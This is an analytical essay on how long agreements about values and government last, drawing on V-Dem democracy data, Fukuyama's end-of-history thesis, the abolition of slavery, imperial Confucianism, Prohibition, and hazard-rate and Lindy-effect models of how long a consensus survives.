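V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the limits that courts and parliaments place on governments. The table shows world averages from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| How the average weights countries | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
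|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 74 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from half in 2005, and 7 per cent lived in liberal democracies. The other 19 per cent lived in countries with fair elections but weaker checks on the government. India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, accounts for most of the rise in the autocracies' share since 2005, because V-Dem no longer counts it as a democracy. This partly explains why the population-weighted average fell three times as much as the average that weights countries equally.

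The most striking recent change was in the United States. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"*, the country's democracy score fell by 24 per cent in one year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. Its ratings for elections did not change, but V-Dem updates those only in years with a national election.

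Expert ratings of democracy can be too gloomy. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little global decline up to about 2020. However, their data stop before recent events in the United States, and they do not show democracy spreading either.

Fukuyama gave no date for his forecast, so it could still come true. But so far it has done worse than the forecast of religious decline, which was at least right about the direction in most rich countries. The level of democracy the average person lives under has been falling for more than twenty years.

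### What people say they want

V-Dem measures how countries are governed, not what their people value. A coup can turn a democracy into an autocracy overnight without changing anyone's opinion of democracy, and the United States' score changed by a quarter in 2025 without a comparable change in Americans' values. The figures are therefore direct evidence on the forecast about how people will be governed, but only indirect evidence on the claim that people agree about how they should be governed.

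They even lend that claim some support. By V-Dem's count, 28 per cent of the world's people live in closed autocracies. Another 46 per cent live in autocracies that hold multiparty elections but do not make them free or fair. Rulers who hold such elections presumably think they need to look democratic. This shows which ideal is respectable, but a rigged election may be as insincere as the sign in Havel's greengrocer's window, so it doesn't show what anyone believes.

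Opinion surveys offer more direct evidence. In 2023 Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries about different systems of government. In the median country, 77 per cent said representative democracy was a good way to govern, and 26 per cent said the same of a strong leader unrestrained by parliament or the courts. But 58 per cent approved of letting experts decide instead of elected officials, so many people evidently liked more than one system. In addition, 59 per cent were dissatisfied with how democracy was working in their country. The survey did not include China or Russia.

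Support for democracy may be weaker among the young. The political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk reported in 2016 that about 72 per cent of Americans born in the 1930s considered it essential to live in a democracy, compared with about 30 per cent of those born in the 1980s. However, they counted only people who chose 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. Erik Voeten and other critics replied that the average answers of young and old were much closer together.

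People also mean different things by "democracy". In an international poll in 2022, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents called their country democratic, compared with 49 per cent of Americans. Some of the Chinese respondents may have been giving the safe answer. Others may think that a democracy is any government that serves the people, which is how the Communist Party describes its own rule. Surveys therefore show wide agreement on democracy in name, but much less on the competitive elections and limits on power that Fukuyama meant by it.

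### China, nationalism and religion

Samuel Huntington, who had taught Fukuyama, thought that liberal democracy was a product of Western Christian culture and would not take root elsewhere. In the 2006 afterword, Fukuyama agreed that it had Christian origins but compared it to the scientific method, which began in Europe and now works for everyone. The comparison is limited because an election settles a dispute only if the losers accept the result, while a vaccine works even if the patient doesn't believe in science. The democracies in South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana are better evidence against Huntington.

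China is the most obvious counterexample, since it has become rich and powerful under one-party rule. Fukuyama has always accepted that dictatorships can modernise, but he distinguishes their success from the appeal of their ideas. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Fukuyama reflects on 'End of History'*, he still maintained that liberal democracy had no real competitors 25 years after the essay. Many governments buy Chinese surveillance equipment or admire Chinese growth, but few political movements campaign for Communist Party rule.

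Fukuyama argued in 1992 that Western Europe had tamed nationalism, as it had tamed religion after the wars of the Reformation. He later described the European Union as a fuller expression of the end of history than the United States. Nationalist parties have since led governments in Hungary, Poland and Italy, all EU members. In 2014 Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, announced that he was building an "illiberal state". Such a state may be a more serious rival to liberal democracy than the Chinese system because it keeps elections and rejects only the limits on whoever wins them. People can therefore support it and still tell pollsters that they believe in democracy.

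After the attacks of 11 September 2001, political Islam seemed the leading challenger to liberal democracy. Fukuyama replied that it borrowed more from European fascism and communism than from Islamic tradition, and that Iran, Saudi Arabia and Sudan were not attractive models. His prediction that it would win few converts outside the Muslim world has held. He also cited Indonesia, Turkey, Mali and Senegal as evidence that Muslim countries could be democratic. V-Dem now classes Indonesia as an autocracy, Turkey has jailed its president's main rival, and soldiers have ruled Mali since 2020. Only Senegal still supports his point, although the ambitions of presidents and army officers explain the other three cases at least as well as religion does.

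Fukuyama's one large concession in the afterword was that his book lacked a theory of how countries acquire a working state, without which they get neither growth nor stable democracy. He called his view of history only "weakly deterministic" and said leaders and voters could still make a great difference.

### Revolt out of boredom

Fukuyama expected that some people would not enjoy the end of history. According to Quillette's *Last Man Standing*, a review of his memoir, he called it "a very sad time" in his 1989 essay and suggested that centuries of boredom might start history again. The "last man" in the title of his book *The End of History and the Last Man* is Nietzsche's term for a comfortable person with no ambition to be better than anyone else.

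In the book, Fukuyama warns that if an earlier generation has already won the fight for a just society, some people will fight against that society because they cannot imagine a life without struggle. His examples are the Paris students of 1968 and the crowds that cheered for war in August 1914. He quotes a German law student who, on his way to the front, called war stupid and destructive but thought that being ready to sacrifice mattered more than the cause. Later research has weakened the 1914 example. The historian Jeffrey Verhey found that enthusiasm for the war was far from universal in Germany. It was strongest among students and the urban middle class, which still partly fits Fukuyama's argument because they were the people most likely to be bored.

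Democracies can give ambitious people harmless ways to excel, such as business, sport and mountaineering. Kojève thought he had seen the same thing in Japan, where centuries of peace had produced rival schools of flower arranging and the tea ceremony. In 1992, Fukuyama included Donald Trump's property development among his examples of safe outlets. He thought the danger of revolt was small at the time, because young American lawyers seemed far more likely to become last men than warriors. He also thought a return to violent struggle would wreck the modern economy, and that few countries would accept this for long.

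Fukuyama is now much more worried. In his memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man* (September 2026), he writes that the problems of rich democracies are ones of "extraordinary affluence", not deprivation or gross injustice. Quillette reports that he blames much of the past decade's political turmoil on the urge to struggle for its own sake. According to the introduction to a Jacobin interview, *The American Right Has Gone Off the Deep End*, he sees Trump and Vladimir Putin as men who refuse to accept the losses that come with progress and look back to an age of heroic conflict.

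If boredom were the main cause, the safest and richest democracies should be in the most trouble. Yet Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest scores on V-Dem's index. Many of the countries where democracy has declined are poor, and comfort is an implausible explanation for the coups in the Sahel. Boredom could still matter in the United States, but so could the financial crisis of 2008, immigration and social media. The theory also makes it easy to ignore what people say they are fighting for. In a recent interview, Fukuyama suggested that American students who camped out in support of the Palestinians mainly wanted others to see them struggling for justice, but one could say the same of almost any protest, including those of 1989.

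### The technology exception

Fukuyama has long treated science as the real weakness of his thesis. Early critics objected that history could not have ended because science had not, according to *Natural Right and Biotechnology* in the Claremont Review of Books. In his 1999 essay "Second Thoughts", quoted in Walker's *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, he accepted that history has no end as long as natural science has none. By his own argument, liberal democracy is final because it satisfies human nature, so a technology that changes human nature reopens the question of which system is best.

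*Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama's book on biotechnology, describes how this might happen. Rich parents might routinely select embryos for intelligence and looks until social classes differed genetically. Equal rights depend on a belief in natural equality. Thomas Jefferson expressed this belief by saying that most people are not born with saddles on their backs. Genetic engineering could in effect produce some people who were born to rule the rest. New drugs might also let people choose their personalities. A pill that gave everyone self-esteem could make people feel recognized without anyone granting them rights.

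Fukuyama wrote *Our Posthuman Future* as a warning rather than a prediction. He wanted governments to regulate biotechnology and rejected the idea that nobody can stop a technology from advancing. He was much less concerned about computers. He thought Orwell had been wrong about them, because personal computers and the internet had let citizens watch their governments instead of the reverse.

He has since changed his mind about the internet. In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, he says that it spread information so widely that people no longer share a common set of facts, and he finds it hard to imagine democracy working without one. He also extends the exception to all technology, so political systems would stop changing only if technology stopped changing. That condition is close to what writers on lock-in call technological maturity.

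This wider exception damages the original argument. In 1992 Fukuyama argued that science gave history its direction and would even protect democracy from a revival of violent struggle. But he later wrote that heavy industry had strengthened central governments, and that the internet had dispersed power and then undermined democracies. If new technologies push politics in different directions, the steady growth of science does not lead to any particular political system.

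Fukuyama told Walker that general-purpose AI would have huge consequences, but he would not say whether it would help or harm democracy in China. He compared such questions to asking Thomas Edison to foresee every use of electricity. He expected society to adapt more slowly than AI develops, and thought the central question was whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions. He also doubted that a superintelligent system could design something better than liberal democracy, because political judgement depends on local knowledge and trial and error.

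Past governments tried to make people obedient with labour camps and propaganda, and Fukuyama thinks they failed because human nature resisted. He fears that genetic engineering and drugs might succeed. A regime could then lock in its official values without satisfying its subjects' desire for recognition, because they would have lost the urge to demand it.

### What would refute the thesis

These defences cover most of what could happen. The fall of a dictatorship counts as support for the forecast, while the survival of one can be explained by saying that the ideal has not yet spread everywhere. If voters in a rich democracy choose a strongman, boredom may be the explanation. If an entirely new system appears, its supporters will probably have used some new technology, so that case is covered too.

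Fukuyama did tell Walker that he would give up the thesis if, in another fifty years, China were the leading power, as the United States once was, and everybody wanted to emulate it. He added that "we're halfway there", and blamed the failures of American democracy as well as China's success. This test is fair because anyone could check whether new governments and political movements were copying China. But it is also demanding, because the agreement of 1989 could break up without any one ideology replacing it. China, Russia, Iran and the Gulf monarchies might each justify their rule in their own way and seek no converts, while support for liberal democracy shrank to a few dozen countries. Liberal democracy would then no longer be a worldwide ideal, but the test would not be met because it would still have no worldwide rival.

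Fukuyama's claim about ideals could also remain true without affecting how anyone lives. Suppose that in 2075 three autocracies control all the most powerful AI systems, and 80 per cent of people tell pollsters they would prefer liberal democracy. Fukuyama would have been right that no other ideal could compete with it, but the three governments could still lock in their own values.

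## Agreements and forecasts that held

Failed forecasts are easier to remember than agreements that lasted, so any estimate of how long agreement usually lasts must also include cases where people kept agreeing, or where societies became more alike much as scholars had predicted.

### The rejection of slavery

The clearest example of a lasting moral consensus is the rejection of legal slavery. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that almost every moral tradition has described slavery as "against nature" in some way. People who held that view usually found reasons to put up with it anyway, and Brown compares them to people today who dislike cruelty to animals but eat meat.

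Organised opposition to slavery came late. In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to end Britain's slave trade, which was then flourishing. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. By then, about a fifth of British men over 15 had signed petitions against slavery. The United States abolished it in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Ethiopia in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in the early 1980s. The consensus against slavery is therefore nearly two centuries old in Britain but has included every country for less than fifty years.

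Forced labour outlasted legal slavery in many places. *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser, 2026) uses expert ratings to date the end of large-scale forced labour in 174 countries. It counts forced labour as large-scale if the state accepted or organised it, or if it was substantial and the state could not or would not contain it. According to figures Human Progress quotes from this work, almost 100 countries still had large-scale forced labour at the end of the Second World War, 31 did in 1975, and nine did in 2024.

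By this measure the Soviet Union stopped only in 1954, after Stalin's death, and China in 1979. Neither government defended owning people, yet both forced huge numbers of people to work in camps. Herre and colleagues admit that one could reasonably still include China because of reports that it forces Uyghurs to work. The world agreed only that no one may legally own another person, which is narrower than rejecting forced labour.

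Even that agreement is not fully reflected in law. Monash University's *Major new database reveals slavery is still not illegal in half the world's countries* describes a 2020 review of 193 countries, which found that 94 had no criminal law against slavery. Many governments had only repealed the laws that allowed people to own slaves, assuming that slavery could then no longer exist. This oversight suggests that they took the consensus for granted, but it also leaves victims with little protection.

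Brown says that nobody today argues for restoring slavery, which is almost true. In 2014 Islamic State enslaved thousands of Yazidis in Iraq and published a religious defence of it. In January 2026 the Taliban issued a court code that makes some punishments depend on whether the offender is free or a slave. ReliefWeb's *COI Query* reports that some sources think the code indirectly authorises slavery. The Taliban did not announce the code, and an Afghan human rights group revealed it.

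Most governments still condemn slavery. UN Ghana's *Ghana Leads Historic UN Vote Declaring Slave Trade the Gravest Crime* (2026) records that 123 countries supported a General Assembly resolution in March calling the transatlantic slave trade and the enslavement it fed "the gravest crime against humanity". Three voted against and 52 abstained. Ghana had linked the resolution to reparations, so voting against it did not imply support for slavery.

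### Whether abolition was inevitable

Historians have argued since 1944 about whether slavery was bound to end. That year, Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century, but that the claim about ideas held up better.

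The costs of abolition also count against Williams. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill notes that the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half after emancipation. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. Britain then spent decades using its navy and diplomats to suppress other countries' slave trades, which would have made little sense if the trade had been dying anyway.

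Brown's alternative, in *Moral Capital* (2006), begins with the American Revolution. Americans and Britons blamed each other for slavery during the quarrel, which turned a familiar evil into a political issue. After losing the war, many Britons wanted to recover a sense of moral worth, and opposing the slave trade offered a way to do it. Evangelicals also hoped to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their group identity. Brown thinks that without the war, London would hardly have dared to interfere with slaveholders in its richest colonies.

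MacAskill draws on Brown but uses "contingency" in a slightly different sense. Wyman-McCarthy explains that Brown stresses how unusual the circumstances were, whereas MacAskill stresses the activists' choices. If Brown is right, the same activists would probably have failed in 1750. If the activists mattered most, a few early deaths in the 1780s might have changed the outcome. Brown, however, thinks Britain might still have had a movement, in a different form, if its leading organiser had died as a child.

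It is less clear how unlikely abolition was, and Brown's own statements differ. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says he is not calling abolition unlikely or highly contingent, only denying that modernization would naturally have produced it. The milder claim is easier to defend, and he supports it by noting that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

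But economic change could have ended slavery without persuading slaveholders, by making other people more powerful. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) tested this idea with about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Industry might have increased petitioning, or places that already opposed slavery might have happened to industrialise. To find out which, Figueroa and Fouka estimated each parish's industrial growth from underground coal and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, both of which existed long before the campaign. Parishes with these advantages petitioned more as industry grew.

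Manufacturers were the largest group among the identifiable signatories of a Manchester petition of 1806, and they signed earlier than merchants or lawyers. In Parliament, 30 per cent of MPs with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 15 per cent of the gentry, 7 per cent of the titled nobility and only one manufacturer. Nobles were less likely than merchants to have such links but did not support abolition more, which suggests that money alone did not decide votes. Their speeches also appealed less to fairness and the avoidance of harm than those of other MPs. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already held values that favoured it.

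This result weakens Brown's position without refuting it. When the podcast's host suggested that wealth and education might have turned people against slavery, Brown rejected the idea, pointing out that the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He allowed that economic development might have contributed through the middle classes, and that historians had not settled the connection between industry and antislavery. The petitions show where in Britain the campaign found support once it existed, but not whether an industrial Britain would have started one without the American war.

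The other countries provide little additional evidence, because most of them acted under British influence. Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, seven years before the London society existed. Enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791 and won their freedom, and the British troops who invaded in 1793 tried to preserve slavery there. Still, these cases are too few and too closely connected to show how often abolition would happen if history ran again. The evidence doesn't settle MacAskill's question of whether abolition resembles electricity, which most advanced societies would have adopted eventually, or the necktie, which spread around the world by accident.

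In either case, a consensus that began by accident can still be stable. The chance that Britain will restore slavery next year is close to zero, no matter how likely a British antislavery movement was in 1780.

### Confucianism in imperial China

Chinese governments kept Confucianism official for about two thousand years, much longer than any country has prohibited slavery. In 136 BC Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty gave official posts to scholars of five ancient texts, the Five Classics, and twelve years later he founded an academy to train officials in them. Later dynasties chose some officials by written examination. From the Song dynasty onward, which began in 960, these examinations were the main route to high office.

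The examinations passed the doctrine from one generation to the next. A family that wanted its son to become an official had him memorise the classics from early childhood. If he passed, he gained status, legal privileges and perhaps a government post, and he then judged or taught younger candidates. Most candidates failed, but they too had spent years learning the same books. The system worked, and produced an apparent consensus, whatever anyone privately believed.

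Confucianism changed more than its name suggests. Han scholars such as Dong Zhongshu read the classics as a guide to the cosmos, in which floods and eclipses were Heaven's warnings to a bad ruler. More than a thousand years later, Zhu Xi (1130–1200) built a philosophy around a rational principle that he thought was present in all things, partly in answer to Buddhism. He told students to begin with four shorter texts instead of the Five Classics. The Song court banned his teaching as "false learning" in the 1190s, but in 1313 the Mongol rulers of China made his commentaries the basis of the examinations, and they remained so for almost six hundred years.

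Rulers also edited the doctrine to suit themselves. Mencius, the most revered Confucian after Confucius, had taught that the people matter more than the ruler. In 1394 the founder of the Ming dynasty had 85 passages cut from the *Mencius*, though the full text was later restored.

Practical morality changed too. In 1050 the Confucian statesman Fan Zhongyan set up a family trust that helped pay for widows to remarry. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, the state put up monuments to widows who refused to remarry. Both policies had respectable Confucian defenders, so someone who knew only that China would still be Confucian in 1700 could not have predicted how it would treat widows.

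The official doctrine collapsed soon after the state stopped rewarding it. After China lost a war to Japan in 1895 and suffered a foreign invasion in 1900, senior officials concluded that it needed engineers and modern officers. They told the court that parents would not send their sons to the new schools while the old examinations still led to government jobs. The court abolished the examinations in 1905. Within about a decade, students at the new universities were publicly blaming Confucius for China's weakness.

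The monarchy fell in the same period, so we cannot tell how much of this was due to the examinations alone. Confucian habits also outlasted the official doctrine. Inglehart and Baker still found a distinctive pattern of values in historically Confucian societies in the 1990s, long after governments had stopped examining their officials on Zhu Xi.

### Smaller families and mass schooling

Some forecasts of convergence also did well. The most successful was the theory of the demographic transition, which American demographers, including Frank Notestein, developed in the 1930s and 1940s. In a poor farming society, women have many children and many of the children die, so the population hardly grows. Better food and medicine then reduce deaths while births remain high, and the population grows quickly. Finally, parents choose to have fewer children because they expect them to survive and have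 to pay for their schooling.

Women around the world had about five children on average in the early 1950s and have a little over two today. The number fell in Catholic, Muslim, Buddhist and communist countries. In Iran, it dropped from more than six in the early 1980s to about two by the mid-2000s, under a government of Islamic clerics. Sub-Saharan Africa still averages more than four, but the number is falling there too.

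The theory predicted the direction of change in birth rates much better than its timing or end point. *Convergence Theories* cites the demographers Ansley Coale and Michael Teitelbaum, who objected that the theory explained little about when birth rates would fall or why regions of one country differed. French families became small in the late eighteenth century, before France had much industry, and France looked like an exception until other countries followed. Many demographers expected birth rates to settle near two children per woman, the level that keeps a population steady, but South Korea's fell to about 0.7 in 2023.

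Schooling converged as well. Inkeles and Sirowy found convergence in 18 of 30 features of education systems and divergence in only one, and called the tendency "pervasive and deep". They attributed it both to the similar needs of complex economies and to governments copying one another through bodies such as UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency. About nine in ten children of primary-school age now attend school. The Taliban have barred girls from secondary school since 2021, which shows that a government can still reverse the trend if it is willing to accept the consequences.

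These successes concern what people do more than what they value. Iranian and Italian couples can both decide to have two children while disagreeing about God, marriage and the state. Two countries can have the same school grades, examinations and teacher training but teach opposite versions of history. Inkeles's work on the family shows the same limit. Women gained independence and parents lost authority in many countries, but the amount of housework husbands did and respect for elders in many Asian societies proved resistant to change.

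### Writing values into law

People who want a value to last often put it in a constitution, which is usually harder to change than an ordinary law. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, uses constitutions adopted since 1789 to estimate that half of all national constitutions end within 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living.

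Constitutions lasted longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed, and written with the participation of more groups. Those that survived often allowed change, which is a problem for anyone hoping to fix values permanently.

How long a constitution lasts is only a rough guide to how long its values last. France replaced its constitution in 1958 and remained a democracy. The interpretation of a constitution can also change while its words stay the same. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it ruled that the same promise forbade segregation in public schools. Judges die and their successors read the text differently. A dominant power could prevent such reinterpretation with the kind of AGI-enforced constitution that Forethought describes, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

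Prohibition was the most dramatic failure. The Eighteenth Amendment, which 46 of the 48 states ratified, banned the making, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks in the United States from January 1920. Repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 states could have blocked it. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the amendment, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed the repeal in December 1933.

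The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime, has been in force since 1865. It has the same legal protection as the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition and was repealed after 14 years, so the amendment procedure cannot explain why the Thirteenth has lasted so much longer.

### Why some agreements lasted

Abolition changed who had a stake in slavery. Before 1865, slaveholders had great wealth tied up in slavery and controlled the governments of the Southern states. Emancipation destroyed that wealth and created four million free people who would resist its return. White Southerners did not suddenly become egalitarian, and their governments soon found other ways to exploit black workers, including forced labour by convicts. But no large group could easily profit from restoring legal ownership of people. Prohibition also destroyed an industry,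 but it left millions of drinkers with a reason to oppose it. During the Depression, the government also wanted the tax revenue from alcohol.

Smaller families and mass schooling needed even less agreement. A couple who want to give two children a good education have their own reasons to stop at two, whatever their neighbours believe. Confucianism, by contrast, needed a state that kept rewarding people for learning it. The rewards sustained it for centuries, but they made the official doctrine dependent on rulers, who could rewrite it and who ended its privileges once it no longer served them.

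Lasting agreements also tend to be narrow. A person can reject slavery and hold almost any view about religion, taxes or the family, so changes in those views rarely threaten the ban. Bell's consensus covered the whole management of an economy, and inflation was enough to unsettle it.

These differences are easier to see afterwards than in advance. Prohibition was repealed within 14 years, but in 1920 a supporter could have argued plausibly that closing the breweries had removed the main interest that would fight for repeal, much as emancipation had removed the slaveholders.

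## What the record says about the lifespan of a consensus

Agreements about how to live or govern have lasted anywhere from less than a generation to centuries. The table compares the agreements behind the famous forecasts with three others.

| Who agreed | What people forecast | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western intellectuals and governing parties, on the mixed economy | The age of ideology was over | About 25 years after the Second World War | Inflation and slow growth in the 1970s, and a generation with different memories |
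| Citizens of the Soviet bloc, in public | The Soviet and Western systems would merge | About 40 years | Moscow stopped sending troops, and hidden dissent came into the open |
| Highly educated people in many countries, on individual freedom | Western values would spread with wealth | Still holds among many of them | It never became general, and national averages moved apart |
| People in rich Christian countries, on belonging to a religion | Believers would survive only in small sects | Centuries, though it is weakening | New generations are less religious than their parents |
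| Many governments and political movements, on liberal democracy | No rival ideal would replace it | 11 to 23 years from 1989, if it ended when V-Dem's averages peaked | Perhaps not over, but nationalism and China's success have weakened it |
| Nearly every government, on banning slavery | No well-known forecast | Nearly 200 years in Britain, under 50 worldwide | Has not ended |
| China's rulers and officials, on Confucianism | No well-known forecast | About 2,000 years | Military defeat and the end of the examinations |
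| 46 of the 48 American states, on banning alcohol | A leading supporter thought repeal impossible | 14 years | Continued demand for drink, and the Depression |

Some of these dates are rough. V-Dem's peaks, for example, are only weak evidence of when agreement on liberal democracy began to weaken. The welfare state also outlived the wider agreement on the mixed economy.

### Four kinds of failure

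The forecasts failed in four different ways, and only one of them shows directly that shared values are unstable.

Some observers mistook elite opinion for general opinion. Lipset did so when most Americans hardly thought about politics in ideological terms, and Berger came to think that secular professors had made much the same mistake about religion. In such cases the public had never shared the consensus it later seemed to abandon.

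Other forecasters mistook conformity for belief. Much of East Germany's near-unanimous support for its government in May 1989 was feigned, so the collapse of that support within ten months is weak evidence about how long sincere agreement lasts.

The direct evidence that shared values can break up comes from three cases in which a real agreement ended. Western parties of the left and right accepted state-owned industries and strong unions for a generation, and then many stopped. The other two cases, Prohibition and official Confucianism, come with some reservations. State legislatures ratified Prohibition, so the vote may overstate how many ordinary Americans wanted it, and nobody knows how many Chinese examination candidates believed what they had memorised.

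Other forecasters, such as Berger on religion, predicted the right direction of change but the wrong date. Surveys show that an old religious consensus is weakening in rich countries with a Christian past, but Berger's mistake is not evidence of this. The case that religious values change would be stronger if he had been right about the date.

Of the five famous forecasts, only the end of ideology involved a real agreement that clearly ended, though the end of history may turn out to be a second. The predicted merger of capitalism and communism never happened, and neither did Rowen's free China, so neither forecast produced an agreement that could later break up. Counting all five failed forecasts as broken consensuses therefore exaggerates the evidence.

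### What ended past agreements

Six causes of change recur in these histories.

- New generations form their values in different conditions. The students of the 1960s had no memory of the show trials and pacts that had made Bell's contemporaries moderate.
- New technology changes who has power and what people know. Industry strengthened the British manufacturers who petitioned against slavery, and Fukuyama thinks the internet left citizens without a shared set of facts.
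- Outside rivals threaten a society or offer it another model. Japan's victory in 1895 helped persuade Chinese officials that they needed engineers more than classical scholars.
- Hidden dissent allows a consensus to collapse within weeks, because many of its apparent supporters never believed in it.
- Economic or military shocks discredit the people in charge and their ideas. The Depression did this to Prohibition, and the inflation of the 1970s did it to the mixed economy.
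- Some people react against the consensus itself. Bell noticed that young intellectuals found the "middle way" deadening, and Fukuyama thinks comfortable citizens may revolt out of boredom.

Long-running surveys directly support generational change as a cause, but the evidence for boredom is mostly a few writers' impressions.

The causes also work together, as military defeat and a new generation did in China. New generations and reactions against the consensus come from within a society, so they could continue even without wars or foreign rivals, though this leaves open whether AI could stop them.

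### A constant hazard rate

The hazard rate of a consensus is the chance that it ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. If that chance is h every year, the consensus survives t years with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Its half-life is the time it takes for this probability to fall to one half.

The agreement on the mixed economy held for about 25 years. If a consensus of this kind has a half-life of 25 years, it has an even chance of lasting that long, a one in four chance of lasting 50 years, and a one in 16 chance of lasting a century.

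| Half-life | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.7% | 6% | About 1 in a trillion |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 50% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

A consensus with even odds of lasting a thousand years must therefore have a yearly hazard near 0.07 per cent, about a fortieth of the hazard in the first row. People living under a consensus would struggle to tell which of these hazards it faced. The fragile kind has a 76 per cent chance of surviving any given decade and the durable kind a 99 per cent chance, so surviving ten years is only weak evidence that a consensus is durable.

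People also tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4 per cent over a century if the years are independent. Someone who averages the yearly risks instead of compounding them will put the century's risk at 1 per cent.

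Real hazards often change with age. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied 324 pre-modern states spanning five millennia. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last much longer than usual. Firms come closer to a constant hazard. *The mortality of companies* cites research on Italian, Spanish and French firms whose lifespans roughly fit that model.

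Nobody has a comparable dataset for consensuses about values. The risk that such a consensus ends might rise as the people who remember the reasons for it die, as happened with the moderation of Bell's generation. It might also fall once nobody has much to gain from ending the consensus, as happened after the abolition of slavery.

### Why these cases cannot fix the rate

Dividing the number of endings by the total years of agreement gives a simple estimate of a hazard rate. Four agreements in the first table have reasonably clear dates. Prohibition lasted 14 years, the agreement on the mixed economy about 25, and official Confucianism about 2,040, while Britain has rejected slavery for 193 years so far.

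| Agreements counted | Endings | Years of agreement | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 2,272 | 0.13% | 88% |
| All except Confucianism | 2 | 232 | 0.86% | 42% |
| Only Prohibition and the mixed economy | 2 | 39 | 5.1% | Under 1% |

The estimate varies by a factor of almost forty depending on which cases are chosen, and there is no rule for deciding which choice is right. Even if the four cases were a fair random sample, three endings would be too few for a precise estimate. By the usual statistical standard, the true hazard could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.4 per cent a year, a half-life of roughly 180 to 2,500 years.

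The famous forecasts also overlap, so counting each as a separate test overstates the evidence. Lipset both announced the end of ideology and helped found modernization theory. The long postwar boom encouraged Bell, Kerr and Lerner. The collapse of communism both ended talk of capitalism and communism merging and made Fukuyama famous.

How long an agreement lasts also depends on how broadly one describes it. Official Confucianism lasted about two thousand years, but Zhu Xi's version lasted less than six hundred. Broad values nearly always appear more durable than specific ones, because people can reinterpret a broad value without giving it up.

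Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that not knowing the failure rate makes very long lifespans more likely than a single best estimate would suggest. Suppose half of all consensuses have a half-life of 25 years, the other half have a half-life of 1,000 years, and nobody can tell which are which. After a century, 6 per cent of the fragile ones and 93 per cent of the durable ones remain, which is about half of the original group. The durable share has risen from 50 to 94 per cent because most of the fragile ones have ended, even though no consensus has become stronger.

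This process can produce the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. A book that has been in print for three hundred years, for example, will probably outlast one that has been in print for three.

Ord also considers a constant hazard that could be anything from zero up to a maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of surviving t years is then

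S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which over long periods is close to 1/(Kt). If K is 5 per cent a year, about the highest estimate in the table above, a consensus has a 20 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 2 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and one chance in 50,000 of lasting a million. A known hazard of 2.5 per cent, the average of the same range, would give an 8 per cent chance for a century and about one in 70 billion for a thousand years.

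The long tail depends on assuming that a consensus's yearly risk of ending can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every consensus faces at least some minimum risk each year, however small, the odds of survival eventually fall exponentially again.

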